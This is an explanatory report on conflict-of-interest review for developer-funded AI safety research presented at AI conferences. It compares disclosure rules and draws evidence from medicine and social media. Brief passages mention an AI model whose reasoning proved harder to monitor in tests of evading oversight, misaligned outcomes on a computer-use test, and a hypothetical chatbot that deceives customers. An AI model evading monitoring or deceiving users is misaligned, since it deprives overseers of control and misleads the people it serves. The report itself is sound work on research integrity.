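# Conflict-of-interest review for industry-funded AI safety research presented at conferences

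## What is a conflict-of-interest review, and what is it meant to prevent?

In a conflict-of-interest review, a conference organiser compares a speaker's ties to companies with what the speaker plans to present, and decides before the talk whether anything has to change. Organisers of accredited medical courses in the United States have to do this. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to declare their funding, but its handbook contains no comparable check on talks. The review is meant to stop a company's interests from shaping what an audience learns about the company's products, and to give the audience a reason to trust what it hears.

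AI safety research covers whether AI systems can cause harm, how to measure the danger and how to reduce it. It includes tests of whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, training methods meant to make a model honest, and tools that catch misuse. NeurIPS (2026) lists a paper in its journal track that presents one such tool, VLMGuard, which detects malicious prompts for models that take both images and text.

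A developer is a company that builds and sells AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety finding is developer-linked when a developer employs or pays its authors, or supplies them with models or other help. For example, an engineer at a developer might report at a conference that the company's new filter stops 95% of attempts to trick its chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. The number may be accurate, but a high number also helps the company sell the chatbot.

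Company authors are common in the wider field. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) labelled the affiliations on 58,687 papers about language processing and found at least one company author on 27.65% of them, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.68% of the papers had company authors alone, so most papers with a company author came from mixed teams of company and university researchers. The count covers every kind of for-profit company and every topic in language processing, so it is not an estimate for safety research. It also misses ties that do not appear as affiliations, such as grants, shares or free access to a model.

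### Conflict, bias and misconduct

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes it as circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. For a researcher, the primary interest is the integrity of the research. The secondary interest can be money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

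The definition is based on risk, so the engineer has a conflict before testing the filter and still has one after testing it fairly. Bosten and Kleinberg likewise say of their own count that having a conflict does not imply acting on it.

Bias is the distortion that a conflict of interest may cause. Suppose the engineer chooses which trick prompts to test and picks a set that the filter happens to handle well. The reported 95% is then too high, even if the engineer chose in good faith. The National Academies cite research suggesting that even small gifts may sway decisions, and that people may not notice the influence. Bias also occurs without any financial tie, for instance when a researcher has spent ten years defending a theory.

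Misconduct is a breach of the rules of honest research, such as inventing the 95% or copying someone else's results. Conferences punish it. At NeurIPS (2026), the penalties for plagiarism, and for secret cooperation between authors and reviewers, include rejecting all the papers the offender has under consideration and reporting the offender to their home institution. A conflict of interest deserves no penalty in itself, but an author who hides one that the rules require them to declare has broken a rule.

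The National Academies note that the term "conflict of interest" sometimes offends doctors and researchers, and that some institutions have switched to softer phrases such as "relationships with industry". The committee thought this a mistake because the softer words hide the risk. It said that identifying a conflict is a judgement about the situation, not about the person's character.

Two objections to conflict-of-interest review come up often. The first is that others should look at a researcher's record and motives before assuming the worst. The National Academies reply that outsiders usually cannot establish motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. The second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that people should judge the result and ignore the researcher's finances. The National Academies' committee answers that many of the people who rely on a result cannot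 judge it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. It adds that many research decisions are close calls, where the reader has to trust whoever made them.

In AI, the objection is strong when the code, data and model are public, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the test. It is much weaker when the result concerns a model that only its developer can fully inspect. The engineer's audience cannot rerun a test on an unreleased chatbot, so it is in roughly the position of a patient reading about a drug trial.

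According to the National Academies, conflict-of-interest policies concentrate on financial ties because institutions can observe and measure them more easily, and so regulate them more fairly, not because money corrupts more than ambition does. The National Academies also argue that companies exert influence mainly through money, since they cannot award prestigious scientific prizes. This second argument fits AI less well, because a developer can give a researcher early access to a new model, which may help the researcher's career more than a small payment would.

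### What an organiser can do about a conflict

An organiser has four tools, and they run from mild to severe.

The mildest form of review is to collect disclosures. Disclosure means telling organisers, readers or an audience about a financial or other tie, so it covers both the form a speaker fills in beforehand and the slide the audience sees. The form should ask for more than the slide will show, so that the organiser rather than the speaker decides which ties are important. *Standard 3* of the ACCME, the US accrediting body for doctors' continuing education, therefore requires course speakers to report every tie to a company in the field, whether or not they think it is relevant.

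Next the organiser judges which ties are relevant, meaning ties to a company whose products or business the presentation concerns. The engineer's job is clearly relevant to a talk about the employer's filter, but it would have little to do with a talk on identifying whales by their song. This step is harder in AI because developers sell general-purpose models, and many talks concern those models in some way. A talk that criticises a rival's chatbot also concerns the engineer's employer.

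If a tie is relevant, the organiser moves to mitigation, meaning any step that keeps the tie from shaping the content. An independent expert might check the slides. The engineer might explain only how the filter works while somebody else presents the conclusions, or a colleague with no stake in the company might give the whole talk. Mitigation that changes the presentation itself is called adjustment. For example, the engineer might have to add a slide about the 5% of attacks that got through, or cut a claim that the chatbot is now safe for schools.

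Exclusion, which means keeping the person off the programme, is usually the last resort. ACCME, however, has organisers remove owners and employees of companies early on, with a few exceptions, and reserves mitigation for people with looser ties. In AI safety, that order would exclude a company's engineer before anyone had looked at the slides.

### How an AI conference works

Conferences are a main place of publication in machine learning, whereas in most other sciences researchers publish in journals and go to conferences to talk about the work. Acceptance at a leading machine learning conference, such as NeurIPS, counts for a lot in a researcher's career.

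Authors submit up to nine pages of main text anonymously, and NeurIPS tells them to leave out acknowledgments, where researchers normally thank their funders. Reviewers, mostly other researchers in the field, score the paper from 1 to 6. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision. A reviewer with an ethical concern can send the paper to separate ethics reviewers, who comment on it but cannot reject it. NeurIPS (2025) received 21,575 submissions, had 21,921 technical reviewers, and accepted 5,290 papers, about one in four.

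After acceptance, the authors file a final, "camera-ready" version, which carries their names and, at NeurIPS, a statement of funding and competing interests. The reviewers have finished by then, so nobody has assessed the paper's claims in light of that statement. Anonymity usefully keeps reviewers from favouring famous laboratories, but it also keeps them from reading a company's claims about its own product with extra care, unless they guess where the paper came from.

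Then comes the meeting. Most authors present a poster, standing beside a large printed summary and answering questions from whoever stops. A few give a talk to a seated audience, called an oral: there were 87 of these at NeurIPS in 2025. The rest of the programme reaches the stage by other routes:

- Invited speakers get their place by invitation, and need no newly refereed paper behind the talk. NeurIPS (2026) has 13 of them. Of the six in 2025, three listed a company post in their biographies.
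- Workshops are smaller meetings on a single theme, run by their own organisers. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 from 454 valid proposals. The conference judges the proposal, including the quality of the planned speakers, and typically lets each workshop issue its own call for papers.
- The Expo is a day of talks, demonstrations and workshops from industry. Only exhibitors in the two top tiers can apply to NeurIPS (2026) for a slot. An Expo team selects the sessions, and the organisers rule out pure sales or marketing content.

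Exhibitors pay for their place at these conferences. At ICML (2026), another large machine-learning conference, the Diamond level costs $100,000 and includes the chance to apply for an Expo session. The top sponsorship tier at NeurIPS (2025) included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. So one company can fund the event, publish refereed papers there and hold its own talks in the exhibition hall. Amazon Science's *ICML 2026* (2026) has separate sections for sponsorship, accepted publications and a timetable of booth presentations. A newcomer could easily miss that the booth talks have gone through quite different checks from the papers, or through none.

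### Reviewers' conflicts and authors' conflicts

AI conferences already have detailed conflict-of-interest rules, but these mostly cover reviewers who know the author, not industry funding of the research.

NeurIPS divides such conflicts into two groups. A domain conflict arises when a reviewer and an author have shared an employer or institution within the past three years, including through part-time consulting. A personal conflict covers family and close personal relationships, the tie between a doctoral student and their adviser, and anyone who has co-authored original research with the author in the past three years. Everyone lists these ties in an online profile, which the conference uses to avoid assigning papers to conflicted reviewers. Anyone with a possible conflict outside these categories can disclose it to the programme chairs alone. The conference may reject a paper unread if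 an author has left a profile out of date or declared a false conflict to influence who reviews it.

These rules protect the fairness of the decision to accept or reject a paper. They work because a conference can easily replace a reviewer who has a conflict.

An author's financial conflict cannot be resolved this way, because the conference cannot assign a different author to the work. In the engineer's case, the domain rule would stop a colleague at the same developer from reviewing the filter paper, but it would not address the engineer's own stake in the result. Nor would it automatically exclude a reviewer at a rival developer, who has a commercial reason to mark the paper down, since the two have never shared an employer. A conference can therefore follow all its conflict rules and still present a glowing report on a product to an audience that does not know who paid for the report.

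### Why a talk needs separate thought

Reviewing the talk as well might seem unnecessary if reviewers have already checked the paper's claims and the final version lists the funding.

One reason is that reviewers never see the slides. NeurIPS advises speakers to use large fonts and strong contrast, and to avoid flashing graphics and offensive examples. This advice does not address whether the claims match the paper or whether the speaker should mention funding. Speakers are also told to keep text on slides to a minimum, which does not encourage careful disclosure.

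Talks also have less room for detail than papers. The paper can describe the test conditions, the attacks that succeeded and the limits of the result, while the engineer's talk may have one slide with "95%" in large type. That slide can be accurate and still lead the audience to believe something the paper does not support, such as that the filter stops 95% of all attacks, when the test covered only known ones. The plain-language summaries that NeurIPS now requests from authors have the same problem, since they are limited to 150 words, and their intended readers include journalists and policymakers.

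Disclosures are also harder to use in a talk than in a paper. Listeners see a slide for a few seconds, usually at the start, before they know which claims the funding bears on. With a paper, they could return to the funding statement, look up the company and reread the results with that in mind.

In US medical education, ACCME leaves authors' conflicts to the journal's editors when a course is built around a journal article. But if an author comes to present the research in an accredited course, the organiser has to examine that author's ties like any other speaker's.

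Even without a conflict-of-interest review, listeners can put hard questions to the speaker during the session and read the paper afterwards. This is a real safeguard for orals and posters, at least among specialists who know what to ask. It is weaker for invited talks and Expo sessions, which may have no refereed paper.

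## How can a developer's money or access affect a safety result?

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can shape what the public learns about its product without anyone inventing data or breaking a rule. The company decides which of its results to publish, how to design its studies, and which outside researchers get money and which get data. Most of the article's cases come from social media, but they apply fairly well to AI, because a developer controls its models much as Meta controls Facebook. Because the article argues from cases, it is good evidence that these forms of influence exist but weak evidence of how common they are.

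### Results that never leave the company

A developer usually learns about its product's faults before anyone else. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think tech companies may be more likely than most to discover harm during routine work, because their products record what users do. Company researchers generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish. If a finding is bad for business, the easiest course is to do nothing with it. Exxon had accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s and chose not to disclose them. More recently, four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children from its apps and virtual-reality devices. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

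Suppose an engineer reports at a conference that their company's filter stops 95% of attacks. The company might also have tested the filter on requests in Swahili, seen it fail, and not published the result. Nobody would have lied, and the company may even have a good reason for silence, since a paper on the weakness would help attackers. But the audience would have no way to find out about the Swahili test.

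A company can also publish only its good results. Facebook employees reported in one paper that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that hate speech rose during the protests of 2020 and then fell on all platforms, so almost any measure introduced at the peak could have looked effective. They know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. They suspect that Facebook had tried other measures, but outsiders cannot check this.

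A short calculation shows how much selective publication can do by itself. Suppose a safeguard is useless, and a developer tests it 20 times. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, meaning a 5% chance that a useless safeguard appears to work through luck. The chance that one test correctly shows nothing is 0.95. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 show nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one apparent success is therefore

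1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, or 64%.

If each test has a 5% chance of a false success, 14 independent tests are more likely than not to produce at least one. If the developer publishes only the successful test, the paper can mislead readers even if every number in it is correct. The same thing can happen if 20 teams working independently each run one test and only the team with the false success thinks its result is worth writing up.

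A funding statement tells readers that the author works for the developer, but nothing about the other 19 tests. To judge the result, readers need to know how many tests were run. If they knew there had been 20, they could require a false-positive rate of 0.25% for each, which would bring the overall chance of a false success back to just under 5%.

A developer that can test many versions of a model privately may be able to publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by letting visitors vote between two anonymous answers, allowed this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested as many as 27 model variants there in one month before it released Llama 4. The site did not require companies to make every variant public, so a company could keep the best score and drop the rest. Meta broke no rule of the site, since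 an unstated policy allowed a few favoured companies to do this. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but choosing the best of many scores could inflate a safety result in a similar way. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard. The paper acknowledges that some of its authors had submitted models. These ties are a reason to check the paper's claims, just as Meta's interest is a reason to check its own.

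The 64% is too high when the tests resemble each other. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so testing many of them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky result. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate that 27 related variants call for the same extra caution as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants were tested or how similar they were, so no standard correction can fix a published score. Yang and Chen instead calculate, under different assumptions, how many hidden attempts it would take to cast doubt on a published lead. A conference could simply ask the author how many variants were tested.

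### Choices in the design of a study

Even a company that publishes everything has to decide what to measure, for how long and against what standard. When Twitter's researchers studied notes that users attach to misleading posts, they measured how much engagement dropped after a note appeared, by which time most of the sharing had already happened. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, measuring total sharing, before and after the note, would have led to a very different conclusion. An engineer testing a safety filter faces the same sort of choice, because the filter will look better if each attacker gets one attempt than if attackers can keep trying.

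The choice of statistical threshold can also determine whether a study reports an effect. For example, in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), a team of academics and Meta staff, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the US. They paid a random 27% to switch off their accounts for the six weeks before the election, while the others did so for only one week. They then compared the two groups on eight main outcomes, including political knowledge, polarisation and voting.

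Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce support for Donald Trump by 0.026 on a scale where a vote for Trump counts as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. An effect of that size would result if 1.3% of Trump's voters switched to Biden, or if 2.6% of them did not vote. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that a result at least this strong would turn up about 1.5% of the time if leaving Facebook had no effect. That is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, but the team was testing many outcomes, so it converted its p-values into q-values, which allow for the number of tests. The q-value was 0.076, above the team's limit of 0.05, so the result did not count as significant.

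Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this with Meta's research on the benefits of Facebook. An internal study of well-being accepted results with p below 0.1, and studies of voter turnout used the usual 0.05. The finding about Trump's vote would have counted as statistically significant under either threshold, and readers would have learned that Facebook affects how people vote.

This is weaker evidence against the election study than it may seem. Correcting for many tests is good practice, as the 20-test calculation shows, and Allcott and colleagues registered their threshold before they collected the final survey data. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, took no money for the work, and had an agreement that Meta could not block any results. They also disclose the possible effect on Trump's vote in the paper's abstract. The well-being study dates from 2010, and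 different people wrote it. But if studies of benefits use a lax standard and studies of harms use a strict one, the published literature as a whole will make the company look better than it should, even when each team can defend its own choice.

Registering a study plan in advance also doesn't stop the company from changing its product during the study. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the wider election project, which reduced such content while researchers were measuring its effects. Reviewers did not know this when they assessed the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare it to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures the pollution. A developer could likewise tighten a chatbot's filters during an outside test, perhaps for good reasons, and the testers might never notice.

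### Choosing who does the research

A company can influence outside research by funding people who already hold views it likes, without interfering in their work. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. It works because researchers disagree in good faith about methods, and some methods tend to produce results that a company likes. The funded researchers can do more studies, publish more and win promotion. Some become editors and reviewers, and their methods come to seem standard. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from heart medicine, where drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became leading figures in the field.

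A safety study can measure how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests or how much harm a determined user can still do with it. A developer that funds only studies of refusals will probably see better numbers published, and the researchers it funds can truthfully say that the company never interfered.

Funding can affect what researchers study as well as what they find. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. The research may be sound, but it draws attention away from sugar. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in 295 social media papers from leading journals. About half had authors with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. The proportion was higher for research on why people share misinformation and much lower for research on how the platforms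 themselves behave. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

This is consistent with companies steering research towards users' mistakes and away from the design of their products, but the paper acknowledges that it is not proof. People who study users may simply need a company's help more, or be more interested in accepting it.

Access to data or models can influence research, as funding can. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing scheme with Meta, waited almost two years for the data. Several papers had used it before researchers learned that it left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nobody has shown that the omission was deliberate, but the researchers had no other source to check Meta's data against. The independent observer of the 2020 election project called its arrangement with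 Meta "independence by permission". The two lead academics already had ties to Meta and could choose colleagues only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, and Meta had to approve the experiments.

That description is compatible with the academics' control over the analysis, since they could report whatever they found, but only on the questions Meta had allowed them to ask. A developer has the same power when it decides who may test an unreleased model, which version they get and how long they have, regardless of any contract terms on publication. If it leaves out a critic, the effect is one fewer critical study rather than a biased result.

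Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to cut researchers off from companies, because collaboration gives researchers data they could not get otherwise. This is at least as true in AI, where an outsider who refuses all help from developers may have no way to study the newest models before release.

### The evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have measured how often sponsored studies favour the sponsor. The standard summary, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), combines 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

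| Outcome | Sponsored compared with other studies (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked. If 50 in every 100 independent studies did so, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. A claim that a filter works resembles a claim that a drug works, but much of AI safety research concerns harms, so this uncertainty seriously limits how well the review applies to AI.

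Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks for bias, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often (a risk ratio of 0.83, from six papers). This matters at conferences because a short talk may include little besides the conclusions.

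*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of exactly the same drugs with different sponsors, to account for the possibility that sponsored drugs do better simply because companies pick good drugs to test. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials of it against its rival Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial.

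Oostrom also found that the sponsored trials had similar patients, doses and lengths to the others, so visible differences in design explained little of the gap. Most of it arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. Cochrane's checks may have missed the problem because the quality of a published trial gives no information about unpublished ones. The gap shrank after leading medical journals began, in 2005, to require researchers to register trials before starting them, though other things also changed in those years and may have contributed. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, journals that publish research on technology do not typically require registration.

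Later figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison does not control for which drug was tested, so part of the difference may come from what companies chose to test.

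Industry-funded studies do not always report larger benefits than independent ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal tests of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Independent studies found larger benefits than company studies did, although the companies' written conclusions were still somewhat more favourable. Companies may want their early tests to be accurate because a company loses a great deal of money if it takes a weak drug into human trials. AI developers have a similar reason to want accurate internal tests before they release a model, but they may not want the public to see those tests.

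### No equivalent study of AI safety

No published study appears to compare the findings of AI safety research by funding source to see whether developers' results are more favorable than other people's. The nearest work measures other things. Bosten and Kleinberg counted company authors in language research but left for future work the question of whether those authors present their findings differently. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers without funding. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares the citations and topics of safety research from companies and universities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts companies' safety papers by approach and examines which kinds of work the companies have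 reason to pursue.

The medical figures are therefore a reason to suspect bias in AI safety research, but 27% and 49% are not estimates of its size. A researcher could adapt Oostrom's method by finding safeguards that both a developer and outsiders have tested, and comparing the scores. This would be laborious, because models change between tests and there is no standard list of outcomes. The researcher would also have to decide which results favour the developer, and people disagree about that.

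### Which way a developer's interest points

A developer gains from a finding that its chatbot is safe, much as a drug company gains from a finding that its drug works. Such a finding helps sales and gives governments less reason to restrict the product. But many people suspect that developers also gain from alarming findings.

Suspicion of a commercial motive grew in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the most advanced American models were dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports the arguments for such a motive. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, argued that they could use safety to present themselves as the safest bet for investors, which would hold back smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker,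 who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present dangers such as the military use of AI. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre and wanted to choose their own evaluators.

The timing of the appeals for a slowdown also suited them because Chinese companies were offering cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and stricter rules might slow those rivals down. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the AI governance researcher Kristy Loke calls that timing "very suspicious".

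The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that the theory is false. Researchers without company ties worry just as much. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more. The company leaders also held these views before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Ten months before starting OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and asked for regulation. Several employees have also given up very valuable shares to leave and issue the same warnings. The companies defend themselves in a similar way. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most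 advanced models.

This is good evidence that the leaders did not invent their fears to raise money, but much weaker evidence that the companies have no commercial interest in causing alarm, because a sincere belief can also be profitable. Loke and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute both raise the commercial motive but accept that the safety concerns are genuine. A developer can believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer to publicise the dangers of its rivals' models.

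The dispute is also mostly about forecasts and political appeals, whereas a conference talk usually makes a narrower claim, and it is often possible to tell who gains from it. A developer benefits from the claim that its filter stops 95% of attacks. It may also benefit from an alarming demonstration that users can strip the safeguards from a competitor's open-weight model. It probably loses sales, at least at first, after a report that its own chatbot deceives customers. A reviewer who suspected only reassuring talks would miss the developer's interest in the demonstration.

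Developers do publish unflattering results about their own models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that misaligned outcomes on an internal test of computer use had fallen to 3.4%, from 18.8% for an earlier model. According to Tom's Hardware, it also reported that the new model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of its ability to evade oversight, which gives customers a reason to distrust the product. Such disclosures may win a company some trust, and they are useful to other researchers whatever the motive, but outsiders still don't know what else the company found. A developer that ran 20 tests could publish its one success and three embarrassing failures without mentioning the other 16.

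## What do AI conferences ask authors to disclose?

The main AI conferences all have some rule about authors' ties to companies, but the rules differ in what authors should report, when, and to whom. NeurIPS requires a list of funders and outside income in every accepted paper. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, only suggests that authors discuss conflicts of interest if they think their paper raises ethical concerns. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, once required authors to name their funders and explain what each one had done, but has since made its disclosures optional.

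### The NeurIPS statement

The statement has two parts. In the first, authors list outside support for the paper itself. NeurIPS asks about any support they received in the 36 months before submission for any part of the project, including staff, data labelling, hardware, cloud computing and programming. This includes in-kind support (help other than money), so a university team that ran its tests on a developer's free credits has to name the developer.

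The second part covers competing interests, which are financial relationships outside the project. Authors list their ties over the same 36 months to any organisation broadly relevant to the paper. There is no minimum amount, so even a $200 lecture fee counts. Money that a company has promised but not yet paid also counts.

Authors do not have to declare the organisation they list as their primary affiliation. This avoids repeating the name that appears under the title, but the exemption also covers everything else the author gets from that employer. An engineer with $2 million of shares in their employer can file the same statement as a colleague with none. The 2020 version of NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* did not contain this exemption.

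Other authors' shares may also go unreported. NeurIPS's wording, "financial relationships", seems broad enough to include shares, but all of its examples are jobs, payments or gifts, such as honoraria, travel support and donated hardware. A professor who owns shares in a developer but has never worked there might honestly think there was nothing to report.

### FAccT's questions about the funder's role

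For its 2023 conference, FAccT required a much more detailed disclosure, which it modelled on the rules of medical journals. Authors had to list their funders and financial interests, and also describe the role of each funder, sponsor or employer in five parts of the work:

- designing and running the study
- getting access to data and collecting it
- analysing the data and interpreting the results
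- writing, reviewing or approving the manuscript
- deciding to submit it

If a funder had no role in one of these, the authors had to state that too, which makes it harder to hide a company's involvement by leaving it out. An author who writes that a developer had no role in approving the manuscript makes a definite claim that a colleague or a leaked email could contradict.

FAccT did not require authors to list their employer as a funder, but they had to describe its role if anyone there other than the authors had taken part. In one of FAccT's sample statements, a company's legal department helped approve the manuscript and decide whether to submit it. The NeurIPS rule would not require authors at that company to disclose the legal department's role.

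FAccT also defined financial interests broadly, listing patents, royalties, fees for expert testimony and seats on advisory boards. It told authors to include any relationship they were unsure about. Non-financial interests counted if a reasonable person might think they had influenced the paper.

In 2022, FAccT made a basic funding line compulsory and announced that the detailed version would follow a year later. By December 2024, the FAccT (2024) guide for the next conference said only that authors "may include" a section on conflicts of interest. The FAccT (2026) guide for the 2027 conference keeps that section optional and omits the five questions about the funder's role, but it requires authors to state whether they used generative AI to help write the paper. FAccT can therefore reject a paper because its authors hid their use of a chatbot, even though the guide lets them omit that the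 chatbot's maker funded the study.

### One paper under both rules

Suppose a professor tests whether a chatbot from Larkspur, an imaginary developer, will help users write scam emails, and reports that the chatbot refuses 97% of requests. A government grant pays the doctoral student who runs the tests, and Larkspur provides $40,000 in free model credits. The professor's primary affiliation is a university, but Larkspur also employs the professor one day a week for $60,000 a year and options to buy shares. Larkspur's staff advise on which requests to include, and its lawyers read the draft before submission.

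A statement in the NeurIPS format might read:

> Funding in direct support of this work: government research grant; model credits from Larkspur. Additional revenues related to this work: part-time employment with Larkspur.

This is a useful warning to readers. But they cannot tell whether the credits were worth $40 or $40,000, and they do not learn about the share options, which the professor may not have thought of as revenue. They also do not learn that Larkspur's staff helped choose the requests. This is probably the most important omission, because the chatbot might have refused far fewer requests from a different set.

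Under FAccT's 2023 rules, the statement would be longer:

> Funding/Support: A government research grant and model credits from Larkspur supported this work. Larkspur provided access to its model, its staff advised on the choice of test requests, and its legal department reviewed the manuscript. The company took no part in the analysis or the decision to submit. The government funder had no role in the work. The first author works part-time for Larkspur and holds options on its shares. The authors declare no other financial interests.

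Readers now know to look first at the test requests, but they still do not know how much the credits were worth or whether Larkspur's advice changed anything. The staff may have suggested dropping the requests in Swahili, or they may have only corrected some spelling. Readers also cannot tell from the statement whether the lawyers could have insisted on changes. Some companies have a contractual right, known as pre-publication review, to see results before release and ask for changes, redactions or delay. FAccT asks about a single paper, so the answers would not show whether Larkspur had given credits to this professor but refused them to a critic.

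If the professor moved to Larkspur full-time and listed it as the primary affiliation, the NeurIPS statement could list only the government grant. Readers would see Larkspur's name under the title, but nothing about the shares or the lawyers.

Either statement also depends on authors filling it in properly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers whose authors disclosed industry funding and then declared no competing interests.

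### ICML, AAAI, ACL and ICLR

Of the AI conferences, ICML comes closest to having a conflict-of-interest review. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, authors disclose financial conflicts when they submit a paper, before the acceptance decision. ICML's example is industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's product, which describes much developer-linked safety research. The program chairs, who run paper selection, and an integrity chair can see the disclosure, but reviewers cannot. If the program chairs think a conflict matters for judging the paper, they may give reviewers limited details without naming the authors.

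If an engineer tested their employer's filter, the chairs could tell reviewers that an author has a financial interest in it. The reviewers could then check more carefully how the engineer chose the attacks. They would probably also guess where the author worked, since few people outside a company have a financial interest in its filter, so a better-informed review would be less anonymous. The chairs' power to share details is new. In 2025, ICML had authors disclose conflicts to the program chairs but did not say that the chairs could tell anyone else.

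ICML leaves authors to decide which conflicts someone could reasonably think influenced the paper. An author who sees no problem with a consulting job may therefore not disclose it, leaving the chairs unable to assess it.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs a large conference that includes a track on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Authors must follow AAAI's *Publication Ethics and Malpractice Statement* (2024), which requires them to guarantee that they have notified the association of any conflicts and disclosed all financial support for the project. Unlike NeurIPS, AAAI sets no time period and gives no examples. For its 2027 conference, AAAI tells authors to leave funding acknowledgments out of the version that reviewers read.

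The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing. In February 2025, Bosten and Kleinberg wrote that ACL's code of ethics did not require authors to file a conflict-of-interest statement. However, the June 2024 version of ACL's separate publication ethics policy already required authors to disclose confidentially, at submission, any affiliations and relationships that might create a conflict (ACL, 2024). The current policy has the same rule.

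ACL's compulsory disclosure is confidential, so it gives readers no information. Bosten and Kleinberg wanted a simple statement or checkbox that would make conflicts transparent. Authors may also not realise that the rule covers their funding, because the policy refers them to another ACL document, which is about reviewers and chairs who share an employer with an author or have taught or worked with one in the past five years.

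ACL could include a public funding statement in the checklist that authors already fill in about their research. Since the 2025 edition of EMNLP, one of ACL's largest conferences, the checklist has appeared as an appendix to each accepted paper. ACL Rolling Review's announcement, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), lists topics including data, training, possible harms and computing resources, but not funding. Misleading answers can lead to rejection, and the same penalty would apply to answers about funding.

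Under ICLR's code of ethics, researchers must report any possible conflicts of interest, including those that come from their funding. They can do this in an ethics statement, but ICLR only recommends including one, and conflicts are one of many topics it might cover. Authors submit the statement with the anonymous paper, and ICLR rejects papers that reveal who wrote them. An author could therefore disclose a financial interest in the system under test, but could not safely name the company.

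| Conference | What authors disclose | When | Who sees it | Who checks it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
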